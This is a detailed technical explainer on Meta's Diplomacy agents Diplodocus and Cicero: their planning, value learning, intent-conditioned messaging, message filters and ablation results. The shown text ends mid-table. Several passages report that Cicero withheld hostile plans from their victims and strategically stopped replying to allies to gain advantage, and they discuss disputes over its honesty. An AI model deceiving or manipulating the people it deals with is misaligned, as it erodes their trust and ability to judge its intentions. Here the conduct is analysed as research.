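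*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes Diplodocus, an agent that Meta's researchers built using DiL-piKL. When Diplodocus forecasts a turn, it usually draws λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. It then chooses its own action with λ at 0.0001, which lets it take almost any worthwhile improvement. The anchor therefore affects Diplodocus mainly through its training and its forecasts of other players. On the first turn, it uses higher values of λ so that its openings are varied and more like people's.

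Diplodocus trained through self-play much as DORA did, but DiL-piKL replaced regret matching and the human anchor stayed fixed throughout. This produced a value function for games between strong players who still play like humans. It is especially useful for positions that require accurate play, such as stalemate lines. A stalemate line is a defensive formation that no attack can break if the defender gives the right orders every turn. A model of ordinary human play undervalues it because the model predicts that the defender will make a mistake.

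The fixed anchor also prevented the drift that had affected earlier self-play agents. DORA and a similar agent that started from networks trained on human games became worse at predicting human moves during training. Diplodocus became much stronger while its predictions stayed accurate.

The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different values of λ: 0.0001 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low, and 0.01 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-High. In games against a mixed group of programs, their average scores were 29% and 28% respectively, compared with 20% for the best earlier agent. But five of the eight programs in the group used DiL-piKL, which may have favoured Diplodocus.

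### The Diplodocus tournament

Games against people were a fairer test. The researchers organised a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts, recruited through Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. Each game had six people and one program. The players were anonymous and knew that one opponent was a program, but not which one. They had five minutes per turn. They were paid by the hour regardless of results, which reduced the incentive to collude.

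The games were meant to end at random, with a 20% chance of stopping at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance from 1913. Players knew these odds but not the end date, so they could not safely plan a betrayal for the final turn. The contractor who ran the tournament misapplied this rule in the first 80 or so games and ended too many of them between 1909 and 1911.

Four programs played 50 games each: the two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which was trained to play a best response to the human imitation policy. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games. Its Elo ratings account for the opponents' strength and the power each participant played.

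| Participant | Rank | Elo | Average score and standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |
| Lowest-ranked human | 43 | −187 | 1% ± 1% | 7 |

Both versions of Diplodocus were clearly better than the average participant. Two people had higher average scores, but one had played two games and the other only one. The researchers acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the strongest humans. Three experts reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two preferred Diplodocus-Low and one preferred Diplodocus-High.

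BRBot's result makes it harder to say how much the anchor contributed. BRBot also planned against a model of human play, but it had trained without any penalty for departing from that model itself. It still finished only three or four points behind Diplodocus. That gap could be chance, although Diplodocus also did better in games between programs. The ten-point gap between BRBot and DORA is too large for the margins of error to explain easily, and it suggests that knowing how people play mattered more than the exact method of planning. No pure imitation agent took part, so the tournament does not measure how much planning adds to imitation in games with people.

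## How Cicero plans a turn from the board and the conversation

Diplodocus planned from the board and past orders alone, because players in its games could not talk. Cicero adapts Diplodocus's planner, DiL-piKL, to a game where players hold several private conversations each turn and may lie in any of them.

### Listing the possible actions

The planner cannot examine every possible action, so it begins with a short list for each of the seven players. The imitation model that takes Cicero's conversations as input supplies 30 sampled actions per player. But this model is slow, and it would miss some unusual actions that proved strong in self-play. Cicero therefore draws up to 1,024 more samples from a faster policy trained in self-play, whose only inputs are the board and recent orders, and takes the 30 that are most likely under this policy. The imitation model then assigns a probability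 to all 60 actions, and Cicero keeps the 35 most probable. Their relative probabilities become that player's anchor policy.

The imitation model makes the final selection of candidate actions, so the planner may never score a strong action that people would hardly ever play. Human habits therefore limit Cicero's choices even before the anchor strength λ has any effect. When Cicero is planning a message, it also adds one action for itself and one for the recipient from a model of what people usually discuss at such a point. This ensures that the planner considers at least one action that suits the conversation.

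Cicero has to do all this within the five minutes of negotiation in each turn, and it plans again after every message. If it has already sent a message that turn, it keeps its existing list of actions, samples ten more for itself and for each player who has written since, and updates the probabilities. Each conversation also runs on a separate machine. Writing a message takes 10 to 30 seconds, and Cicero restarts a half-finished message to France only if France writes again, so the message may not take into account something Germany wrote a few seconds before it was sent.

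### A separate forecast for each player

Diplodocus forecasts a turn with one calculation for all seven players. In full-press Diplomacy, where players negotiate privately, that calculation would wrongly assume that players know what others have said in private. If Cicero plays Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France cannot prepare for the move because it has not seen the conversation.

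Bakhtin and colleagues ran DiL-piKL six times, once for each pairing of Cicero with another player. If Cicero is playing Italy, for example, the anchor policies for Italy and Austria in the Austria run depend on the board, recent orders, and the conversation between those two players, but not on Cicero's messages to France.

Each run has 256 rounds. In every round, the program draws a value of λ and an action for each of two players, Cicero and Austria. The self-play policy then gives the other five players orders that fit these two actions. A simulator computes the resulting board, and the value function estimates Cicero's and Austria's final scores from it. piKL uses these estimates to update both players' policies for the next round.

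At the end of the run, Cicero keeps Austria's policy as its forecast of what Austria will do. The run also produces a policy for Cicero, but this is closer to a forecast of what Austria expects Cicero to do. Meta describes predicting these expectations as part of the planning. Cicero chooses its own orders later, once it has a forecast for every other player.

The six possible values of λ are roughly 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, all equally likely. Cicero's own λ in these runs comes from the same list, because the other players do not know how closely it follows human habits.

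The spread of values also determines how Cicero deals with lies. It has no component that labels an incoming message as true or false. The message changes the anchor policy, and piKL then adjusts the forecast according to what the sender would gain by doing something else. Suppose England has promised to leave the English Channel, and the anchor policy now gives a 90% probability that it will leave and 10% that it will attack. If everything else stays fixed, the six values of λ give these forecasts on average:

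| Change in England's expected score if it attacks instead of leaving | Forecast probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point lower | 5% |
| No change | 10% |
| 1 percentage point higher | 39% |
| 10 percentage points higher | 69% |

The more England would gain from breaking its promise, the less Cicero relies on that promise. But even when England would gain a lot, the forecast leaves a substantial chance that it will keep its word, because some people do. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the wide range of λ so that Cicero's plans would work both against players who stick closely to what they have said and against those who do not.

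The program also adjusts λ to the position. It simulates 100 continuations up to the next round of negotiation and measures the standard deviation σ of the player's estimated score. It then multiplies every λ by

√(σ² + 0.01²) / 0.05.

The factor is about 1 when σ is 0.05, a typical value at the start of a game, and about 2 when σ is 0.10. It falls to 0.2 in a position where the estimate hardly varies. The researchers had noticed informally that people seem to respond less to a given difference in score when the position is uncertain. Like Diplodocus, Cicero also uses a higher λ on the first turn, in Cicero's case ten times as high.

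### Coordination that Cicero cannot see

Cicero now has a forecast for each of its six opponents, but the opponents also talk to each other. Suppose Cicero is playing England. Germany may have promised to support a French army into either Ruhr or Munich. Cicero cannot determine which, but the German support and the French move will probably match. If Cicero drew the two players' actions independently from their forecasts, many of its simulated turns would contain German support for a move that France does not make.

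To correct this, the program draws 1,000 combinations of actions for the six opponents from the separate forecasts, then gives each combination a weight:

weight = P(all six actions together) / [P(action 1) · P(action 2) · … · P(action 6)].

All these probabilities come from the self-play policy. It does not take messages as input, but its training started from the orders of people who had been talking, so it reflects how often players in such positions coordinate. The weight is above 1 if the actions occur together more often than they would by chance, and below 1 if less often.

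For example, with invented numbers, suppose Cicero's separate forecasts give Germany an 80% chance of supporting a move to Munich and a 20% chance of supporting one to Ruhr, and give France a 60% chance of moving to Munich and a 40% chance of moving to Ruhr. Under the self-play policy, each player is equally likely to choose Munich or Ruhr, but their orders match 90% of the time.

| German support for a move to | French move to | Probability if independent | Weight | Probability after reweighting |
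|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Munich | 48% | 1.8 | 79% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 32% | 0.2 | 6% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 12% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 8% | 1.8 | 13% |

The probability that the orders match rises from 56% to 92%, and Munich remains the more likely target. England can now prepare for a supported attack on Munich rather than for mismatched orders.

This method, called self-normalised importance sampling, can only account for coordination that is usual in similar positions. If France and Germany have quarrelled in private but their orders do not yet show it, Cicero will still expect them to cooperate. The sample of 1,000 draws is also small. Six players with 35 actions each have about 1.8 billion possible combinations, so the draws mainly cover the most likely ones.

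### Choosing Cicero's own action

For each of its own 35 or so actions, Cicero computes the expected final score u(a) against the weighted combinations. It then picks the action with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · ln τ(a),

where τ(a) is the action's probability under the anchor policy and λ is 0.003. This is the same quantity that piKL maximises, applied to a single action. A policy that always plays action a has a KL divergence of −ln τ(a) from the anchor, so subtracting λ times the divergence is the same as adding λ · ln τ(a).

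Suppose the anchor policy gives one action a probability of 60% and another 5%. Their logarithms differ by ln 12, or about 2.5. At λ = 0.003, Cicero prefers the rarer action if it raises the expected score by more than 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points. At λ = 0.3, the rarer action would need an advantage of about 75 percentage points, so Cicero would almost always do what people usually do.

Four of the six values of λ that Cicero uses in its forecasts are at least three times 0.003, before the adjustment for the position. They are higher because a forecast should account for real people's habits and mistakes, and for what they have said they will do. If Cicero used only very low values for other players, it would expect them to find nearly every good move and drop any agreement that was even slightly against their interests. When Cicero chooses its own orders, it has no reason to copy a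 mistake just because most people would make it.

The anchor still has some influence. When several actions have similar expected scores, the second term favours the one that best fits Cicero's conversations. Cicero's promises affect its final choice mainly through this small term.

If Cicero is certain to lose whatever it does, all its actions have the same expected score and only the anchor term separates them. Cicero's developers, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, explained that it then tries to play like a human. This may include retaliating against players who attacked it.

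### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues show how a reply can change Cicero's plan. Cicero plays France and is fighting England, though both would benefit from stopping. It has just proposed a truce, which would let England concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers kept the board the same and gave Cicero three different replies to the proposal.

In the first case, England agrees to leave the English Channel if France, played by Cicero, moves its fleet back to the North Atlantic. Cicero then predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw to the North Sea. It pulls its own fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

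In the second, England refuses because France has fought it all game and it fears a betrayal. Cicero then puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%. It keeps its armies on the coast to defend and sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the third reply, England sets a trap by offering to leave the Channel if Cicero, playing France, moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium. Cicero withdraws its fleet to the North Atlantic but keeps its armies in place, because leaving Kiel and Holland would make it too vulnerable.

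The third case is similar to Russia's false thanks for a convoy to Belgium, which misled the imitation model. In both, a message suggests orders that would hurt the player who receives it. Cicero's planner compares the expected score with and without the suggested moves, so a friendly message is not enough to make Cicero play them. The first two replies show that Cicero's moves depend on the conversation as well as the board, since the same board led to a withdrawal in one case and an attack in the other. However, the researchers chose this position as an illustration, and it does not establish how often Cicero judges other players' intentions correctly.

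### Learning what a position is worth

Every step after the first list of actions depends on the value function. If it overrates a French position without armies in Kiel and Holland, Cicero will fall for England's third reply.

The roughly 100,000 final results from the human games are too few and too noisy to train a good value function directly. The researchers therefore started with a value model based on continuations played by the imitation policy, then improved it by having a program play simulated games against itself.

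Training moves the estimate for each position towards the average estimate for the positions that could come next. If V(s) is the current estimate for position s, the penalty is

½ · ( V(s) − average of V(next position) )²,

where the average runs over the orders that the players are likely to give. At the end of a game, the rules determine the exact score, and this information gradually spreads back to earlier positions. Averaging over many possible sets of orders makes the estimates much less noisy than relying on what happened in one human game.

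People in full-press games coordinate through messages, and simulating all those conversations would take an enormous amount of computation. Bakhtin and colleagues instead used the imitation model that predicts everyone's orders jointly from the board, because its predictions already reflect that coordination.

Ordinary piKL would lose some of this coordination because it holds each player to a separate anchor policy. If Germany and France each choose Ruhr half the time and Munich half the time, separate policies make their orders match only half the time. A value function trained on such games would probably underrate positions where a player depends on an ally. The researchers therefore developed *CoShar piKL*, short for correlated and shared piKL, which uses one anchor for everybody's actions together. The probability of a combination a is proportional to

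τ(a) · exp( Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ ),

where τ(a) is the probability that the joint imitation model gives to the whole combination, Qᵢ(aᵢ) is player i's expected score from its own action, and the sum covers all seven players. If people's orders were independent of each other, this would be the same as ordinary piKL.

With 35 actions for each of seven players, there are more than 64 billion combinations, too many to compute. The researchers instead used a method called *Correlated Best Response*, which needs less computation. For each action a player could take, it uses the current self-play policy to predict likely orders for the other players and the value function to estimate the resulting score. The program draws combinations as if the players chose independently, then reweights them using the joint anchor, much as Cicero does with its opponents' actions during a real turn. It then moves the self-play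 policy a small step towards the result.

Full CoShar piKL would repeat its calculation many times in each position. The less compute-intensive method takes one step per position and relies on training over a very large number of positions to make up for the skipped repetitions. It uses a λ of 0.03 throughout, and the human anchor never changes, just as in Diplodocus's training. The training is still demanding, and the code documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms describes a setup with 256 graphics processors. In simulated games, Cicero scored higher with the resulting value function than with one trained only on human games.

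Players exchange no messages during this training, and the value function has no input for messages. Its inputs are the board, recent orders and a few facts such as the year and the scoring system. If two games have the same inputs, each player gets the same estimated score in both, even if France and England are close allies in one game and have stopped trusting each other in the other. The estimate in effect assumes the relations that are usual in such a position.

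This also means that Cicero did not learn by trial and error which messages win games. More recent research has studied agents whose messages do change during reinforcement learning. One hypothesis in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is that agents propose more explicit exchanges of favours as training progresses.

### Planning talk one turn at a time

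The value function estimates the game's final outcome, but Cicero accounts for the effect of messages only on the current turn's actions. Bakhtin and colleagues call this a limitation and add that Cicero does not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. Its intents include orders for the next turn, but Cicero generates these by imitation alone to save time.

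Austria might make a small sacrifice to help Italy in 1902 and so gain a loyal ally for 1904. Cicero can value the help if it leads to a better board this turn, and can allow for how such orders usually affect later play. But it cannot work out that Italy will be grateful because of what Austria wrote, or that a broken promise will make Italy doubt the next one. This is a serious gap because, according to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), long-term trust can be critical to success in the game.

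Cicero's planning procedure has no step for working out that it will need a particular player's support later in the game and then planning how to win that player over, although Meta's announcement claims that Cicero can do this. Cicero may still appear to do it, because its language model imitates people who cultivate future allies and its value function gives higher scores to positions in which an ally could be useful.

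*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that when an ally rejected a plan Cicero strongly preferred and suggested one that was worse for Cicero, it sometimes stopped replying. Players often excused this as an understandable mistake and kept working with it, leaving Cicero in a much better position. But this worked less well when Cicero did it repeatedly to the same player, and Cicero could lose that player's trust.

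*AI Finds A Way* presents this as a strategy that Cicero learned through reinforcement learning. But Cicero cannot have learned the silence that way, since its self-play contained no messages. Self-play may have taught it to prefer the plan it would not give up, while the decision whether to reply came from a separate model trained on human conversations. The planner had no way to take the lost trust into account. Some later systems at least keep a record of relationships. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models that play the game keep a private diary and, after negotiations, update a label for each relationship, from enemy to ally.

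## How plans become messages

Cicero's planner produces lists of orders, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns them into English. Meta's researchers started from R2C2, a model that Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, built for a chatbot. R2C2 had learned from 1.5 billion Reddit comments, each with the thread leading up to it, and from about 100 billion tokens of other English text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

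The researchers then trained the model on the nearly 13 million messages from human Diplomacy games. It learns in the same way as Cicero's model of human orders and takes the same kinds of input, plus the time since the last message, but it predicts the words of a message instead of orders. When Cicero writes, it draws each token at random from the most probable ones that together make up 90% of the probability, which rules out very unlikely words.

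A model trained only to imitate human players' messages writes what a human player might write in the same situation. It has no information about Cicero's plan, so it could offer England support for an attack that the planner has just rejected. Cicero avoids this by adding the planned orders, called the intent, to the model's input.

### Labelling the human messages

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, had worked on a similar idea earlier. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) separated "what to say" from "how to say it" in a game where two players divide up books, hats and balls. The program first chose one of 50 codes and then wrote a sentence to match. Each code stood for a message's effect on the rest of the conversation, including the deal the players would probably reach if they stopped talking there. The program averaged 6.75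 points against a model that wrote word by word, while a copy of that model averaged 5.33 against the same opponent. Reinforcement learning could also improve the choice of code without damaging the program's English.

Cicero's intents are readable orders instead of learned codes. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the actions that the sender and recipient will most likely take, this turn and over the next few, if neither writes anything more. The human games aren't labelled with intents, and the orders that players eventually gave are a poor substitute. If France promises to leave the English Channel and then attacks from it, labelling the promise with the attack would teach the model to express an intended attack as a peaceful message. The label would also be wrong if France meant the promise but changed its mind ten messages later.

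The researchers therefore trained a second model, the intent model, to predict players' orders from their conversations, and used its predictions as labels. Before training it, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most like lies from the data. They found these turns by using a version of the dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn. This method can only find lies that people tend to complain about, so lies that nobody noticed probably stayed in the data.

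To label a message, the program removes everything said after it, so later changes of plan don't affect the label. It then adds two invented messages in which the sender and recipient each tell the other, "I've entered those orders," so that the intent model predicts what the players would do if they had agreed. When the model predicts the recipient's orders, its input includes only the conversation between these two players, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

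Context matters because a message often doesn't name the move it refers to. In one example, England offers to support the French army in Belgium, and France answers that the army is moving to Holland. England then writes, "Alright i'll support you in". The correct label is an English fleet in the North Sea supporting the French army's move from Belgium to Holland.

The researchers labelled 194 messages by hand and checked how often the model's predictions contained the right orders. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) gives the effect of each improvement:

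| Intent model | Predictions containing the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Also trained on Diplomacy messages first | 87% |
| Also with invented agreement messages | 93% |
| Also without the 5% of turns most like lies | 97% |

The last step corrected only about eight of the 194 labels, so the benefit of removing likely lies is less certain than the total improvement. The test also covers only messages that refer to particular orders, and many don't. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, annotated 8,878 utterances from human Diplomacy games and found no intended move in 4,412 of them, including "Lemme think about your idea". The label for such a message is a forecast of what the players would do anyway and has little to do with the words.

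The dialogue model still learned from all the messages, including the lies. If the labelling works, France's false promise is labelled with a withdrawal from the Channel, because that is what the message describes. It then becomes a harmless example of how people write about withdrawing. During play, the model receives the orders Cicero really plans to give, so its messages should describe those. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes that this was enough to make Cicero honest.

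### Choosing what to propose

Cicero's half of the intent is the single action it currently plans to play. For the recipient's half, the program uses two sets of probabilities, one from the planner's forecast of what the recipient will do and one from the model of what people usually propose at such a point. An action qualifies if, in each set, its probability is at least a tenth of the highest. Cicero picks the qualifying action that gives it the highest expected score.

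In the earlier example, Cicero plays Austria and asks an Italian army in Tyrolia to support its move from Vienna to Bohemia. With invented numbers, the choice behind that request could look like this:

| Order for the Italian army | Planner's forecast | Probability that a person would propose it | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Austria's move to Bohemia | 30% | 40% | 18% |
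| Hold in Tyrolia | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Attack Trieste | 30% | 1% | 9% |
| Withdraw to Venice | 2% | 12% | 19% |

The withdrawal would suit Austria best, but its forecast probability is below the cutoff of 3.5%, which is a tenth of the highest forecast. The attack on Trieste fails the other test, since people don't ask a neighbour to attack them. Of the two remaining options, support gives Austria the higher score, so Cicero asks for it, even though it forecasts that Italy is slightly more likely to hold. If no action qualifies, Cicero uses the one people would be most likely to propose.

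Bakhtin and colleagues compare the messages Cicero sends under three different plans in a position where it plays England. When it plans to land an army in Belgium with French help, it asks France to support the landing, and when it plans to support France into Belgium, it offers France that support. But two of the plans produce identical messages to Russia, asking whether it would mind an English army in Norway, even though one plan is peaceful towards Russia and the other includes a hostile move into the Barents Sea. Cicero tells Germany about the Barents Sea move but does not mention it to Russia.

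The researchers acknowledge two disadvantages of basing messages on Cicero's real plan. The messages can reveal the plan to the player Cicero is about to attack. People also seldom describe a hostile plan honestly to its victim, so the dialogue model has few human examples to follow and can write odd messages.

### How much the intents improved messages

Bakhtin and colleagues compared three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations from human games. The first received only the conversations, the second also received game information such as the position and past orders, and the third received all of this plus the intents. Two expert players judged the unfiltered messages.

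| Input to the dialogue model | Consistent with the position | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| Also game information | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Also intents | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

"High quality" means notably good compared with what an average human would write. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts real human messages, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens at every step.

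The two experts co-wrote the Cicero paper. They knew that all the messages came from a machine but not which version had written which message. They had also picked situations they found interesting, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary turns.

Adding intents reduced the share of messages inconsistent with the plan from 17% to 7%. A rough calculation that treats the messages as independent puts this improvement at more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The increase in high-quality messages from 29% to 37% amounts to only ten messages and could be chance. The improvement in perplexity mainly confirms that the dialogue model uses the intents. The intent model read each message before labelling it, so the label contains part of the content that the dialogue model has to predict.

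Even with intents, the planner controls only which moves a message discusses, while the tone, arguments and small talk come from imitation. The researchers considered intents that would also specify a tone or mention other players' actions. They decided against them because such intents are harder to label and plan with, and may take the dialogue model too far from its training examples. They say Cicero cannot properly control asking questions, explaining a decision or strategically revealing information. Imitation also passed on some unwanted habits, such as using "he" and "him" too often for other players, as people do on webDiplomacy.

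### Filtering out bad messages

Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, and one nonsensical message could lose it an ally. Mistakes also tended to lead to more mistakes, because the model copied the style of its own earlier messages. The program therefore wrote several candidate messages and ran them through a series of filters.

The first group consists of 16 classifiers that look for nonsense. The researchers trained them to tell real human messages from damaged or artificial ones. Some of the damage was simple, such as changing "Paris" to "Picardy", or deleting earlier messages so that a reply no longer made sense. For other examples, they blanked out half of a message and had a model with no information about the game fill in the gaps, which produced fluent sentences with wrong details. Some classifiers specialised in numbers, negations or reasons after words like "because", where the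 dialogue model often made mistakes, such as miscounting armies by one or two.

The program rejects a message if any of the 16 classifiers exceeds its threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using 1,448 messages that experts had labelled, 348 of them as nonsense. At the chosen settings, the classifiers caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all the messages, which implies that they also rejected about 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones. Filtering reduced the share of nonsense from 24% to about 6%. On a separate set of 362 messages, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense.

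Discarding so many good messages is acceptable because the model can quickly write replacements. In the league games, the classifiers rejected 53% of messages, so Cicero needed about two attempts for each message that passed. The greater danger was that the classifiers would favour bland replies such as "ok", which are unlikely to be wrong. To test for this, the researchers compared message lengths before and after filtering. The median fell by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters, so filtering had little effect on longer messages.

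A second filter checks the message against the intent. A model that predicts orders from conversations estimates the probability of Cicero's planned action, first without the new message and then with it. Suppose Cicero plans to move its fleet to the North Sea, but the candidate message promises that the fleet will stay in the Channel. The promise lowers the estimated probability of the planned move, and the program rejects the message if the drop is more than half a percentage point.

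The evidence for this filter is limited. Among 1,013 messages from games with people, experts found only 20 that contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of those (65%) but also rejected about 240 of the others (24%). The researchers set its threshold on these same messages, so the filter may do worse on new ones. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five simulated games concluded that most rejected messages did not clearly contradict the intent, but that many were bad anyway or "generic waffle". In the league games, this filter rejected 19% of messages.

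The third filter estimates how a message would affect Cicero's score. If Cicero plays France and plans to attack Munich, telling Germany is honest but foolish. For each of eight candidate messages, the program adds the message to the conversation, forecasts the recipient's orders again with DiL-piKL, and calculates the expected score of Cicero's planned action against the new forecast. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 0.7 percentage points, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the program drops the three lowest-scoring messages and chooses randomly among the other five. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time.

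A message can raise this estimate only by changing the forecast of what the recipient will do. Asking Germany to abandon Munich for no reason therefore gains little, because the planner predicts that Germany will see this is a bad move. Experts compared a kept message with a dropped one in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

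Neither the intent check nor the value filter requires Cicero to reveal its plan. A friendly message to Germany that does not mention Munich hardly changes the probability of the attack and gives Germany no warning, so it usually passes both.

Some mistakes got through all the filters. In a test game, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move one army from Venice to Piedmont and another from Apulia to Venice. Italy, played by one of the researchers, said that it was planning to. Later, Cicero wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there. Italy replied, "You suggested I move to Venice!" Cicero's plan had probably changed between the two messages. The intent check compares a message only with the current plan, so it cannot detect a conflict with an earlier one. Some of the nonsense classifiers do receive the earlier messages, but they missed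 the contradiction too.

### Rules written by hand

Cicero's developers also wrote some filtering rules by hand. These reject exact repeats of earlier messages from the same turn, and messages under 20 characters that open a conversation that turn or follow another short message. A list of about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", blocks messages about things Cicero has no information about, such as its supposed personal life.

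The researchers made a separate list of offensive language because ordinary filters don't suit a game in which "Let's attack France" is a normal suggestion. They collected insults from the human games and had the dialogue model produce more by completing phrases like "He's such a...". In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages from the league, the hand-written rules removed about 15%, mostly for being too short. Only four messages were offensive or rude.

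Opening messages were a particular weakness because the model had no conversation to continue. Diplomacy experts therefore wrote a set of good openings, one of which calls the alliance of Austria and Turkey "extremely underrated". Before Cicero writes its first message of a game, the program adds two of these openings to the model's input as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. The model imitates their style, while the intent still determines the moves it discusses. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the opening written with these examples 73% of the time.

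The model that decides whether to write to a player learned from human games how long people wait before sending a message and when they stop. But the website had not recorded when turns began and ended, and the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or after it. The researchers therefore used only its decision on whether to write. Cicero sends the message after 15 seconds, or later if planning and writing take longer. In simulated games, this change made Cicero send about four times as many messages.

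The scheduling model also imitated ordinary players, who write much less than the best ones, and it did not take Cicero's intents as input, so it could stay silent when a plan depended on another player's help. Two more rules compensated for these shortcomings. In the first two years of the game, Cicero tried to write to everyone at the start of each turn. After that, it wrote to any player its initial plan involved in a supporting order, a convoy or a joint attack. The second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of the later turns, but it accounted for less than about 16% of the messages Cicero sent in those years.

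## What planning added in simulated games

Bakhtin and colleagues tested what each part of Cicero contributed by removing parts and having the altered agents play simulated games. Each test placed one agent among six copies of another. The single agent played each of the seven powers 40 times, 280 games in total, so that an easy power such as France could not skew the result. The games ended in the game year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring, in which an equal share is again 14.3%.

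The six opponents were either Ciceros or copies of the imitation agent, which chooses its moves and the subjects of its messages by imitating highly rated players. Running six Ciceros at once takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers tested fewer agents against them.

The standard Cicero in these tests also sent fewer messages than the version that played people. The 15-second rule for sending messages roughly quadruples their number, but the researchers switched it off because the imitation agent did not have it.

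### From imitation to full Cicero

Three of the agents form a sequence. The imitation agent does no planning. The next agent plans like Cicero, but its value function is learned only from human games. Full Cicero uses a value function learned from self-play.

| Single agent | Score among six imitation agents | Score among six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% ± 0.5% |
| Planner with a value function from human games | 25.8% ± 1.5% | 8.2% ± 0.8% |
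| Full Cicero | 32.0% ± 1.7% | 14.3% |

Two of the scores are 14.3% because seven copies of the same agent must average one seventh. The margins are about one standard error over 280 games. By that measure, all the differences between neighbouring rows are too large to attribute to chance. The least certain is the rise from 25.8% to 32.0%, which is about 2.7 standard errors.

Adding a planner multiplies the imitation agent's score by 1.8, whether its opponents are Ciceros or imitation agents. Self-play then multiplies the score by another 1.7 against Ciceros but only 1.2 against imitation agents. Ratios are a fairer comparison here than percentage points, because an agent can score at most 14.3 points below an equal share but much further above it.

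The planner affects both the agent's orders and, through the intents, its messages. Another version of Cicero planned its orders as usual, but its dialogue model received no intents and all its message filters were off. Against six Ciceros, it scored 14.5% ± 1.1%, about the same as full Cicero. In these games, the benefit of planning seems to come from better orders, with no measurable contribution from planned messages.

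The researchers also did not include an imitation agent that always chose the most probable action, although lowering the temperature had not been enough to make imitation competitive in no-press games. They did not include a planner without a human anchor either, so the table measures how much planning helped an agent that stayed near human play, but not whether staying near human play helped.

The self-play step is also ambiguous. Bakhtin and colleagues write that they removed "the RL models", meaning the models trained by reinforcement learning. These could include the self-play policy as well as the value function, and Cicero uses both when it plans.

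Full Cicero probably benefited from playing among its own copies as well. It forecasts opponents' orders using its own estimates of what they would gain, and its copies choose their orders with the same value function. A planner that learned its values from human games lacks this advantage. It may also lose more when it misjudges a position, because Ciceros are better than imitation agents at exploiting mistakes. The self-play step might therefore help less against unfamiliar opponents who play equally well.

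### Tests of the value function and policy on their own

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes further tests that used only the models without dialogue. The researchers called these tests a proxy for games with people, which were too difficult to organise for every version of the agent.

One set of simulated games compared four value functions. In some games, an agent using one of these functions faced six imitation agents. A single model of joint human play controlled all six, so their orders were coordinated. In other games, the agent played in a pool of agents that each searched for good moves independently.

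| Source of the value function | Score against six coordinating imitation agents | Score in a pool of independent planners |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, with each player's orders modelled separately | 45% | 17% |
| Human games, with all players' orders modelled jointly | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play for Diplodocus, the no-press agent | 47% | 26% |
| Self-play for Cicero | 55% | 22% |

All these scores have standard errors of about one percentage point. Diplodocus's value function is the best in the pool, but against coordinating opponents it hardly improves on one trained on human data. Cicero's value function scores eight points higher than Diplodocus's against coordinating opponents and four points lower in the pool. Diplodocus's training assumed that players act independently, while Cicero's assumed that they make private deals, so each works best in the kind of game it learned from. Full-press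 Diplomacy is closer to the coordinating case, so these results support using CoShar piKL as the basis for Cicero's training. But the six opponents coordinate by copying patterns in human orders, and they cannot change their orders in response to an offer.

The researchers also tested policies without search. A policy that imitates people scored 13% against six coordinating imitation agents, slightly less than an equal share, because its orders did not fit with those of the other six. The self-play policy scored 20%. Self-play therefore improves the orders an agent chooses without search, but agents that also searched scored between 45% and 55% against similar opponents.

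The same pattern appears when the line-up is reversed, with one policy controlling six players against a single agent that searched for better moves using models of human play. An equal share for the six players combined would be 85.7%.

| Policy controlling six players | Combined score of the six | Score left for the lone planner |
|---|---|---|
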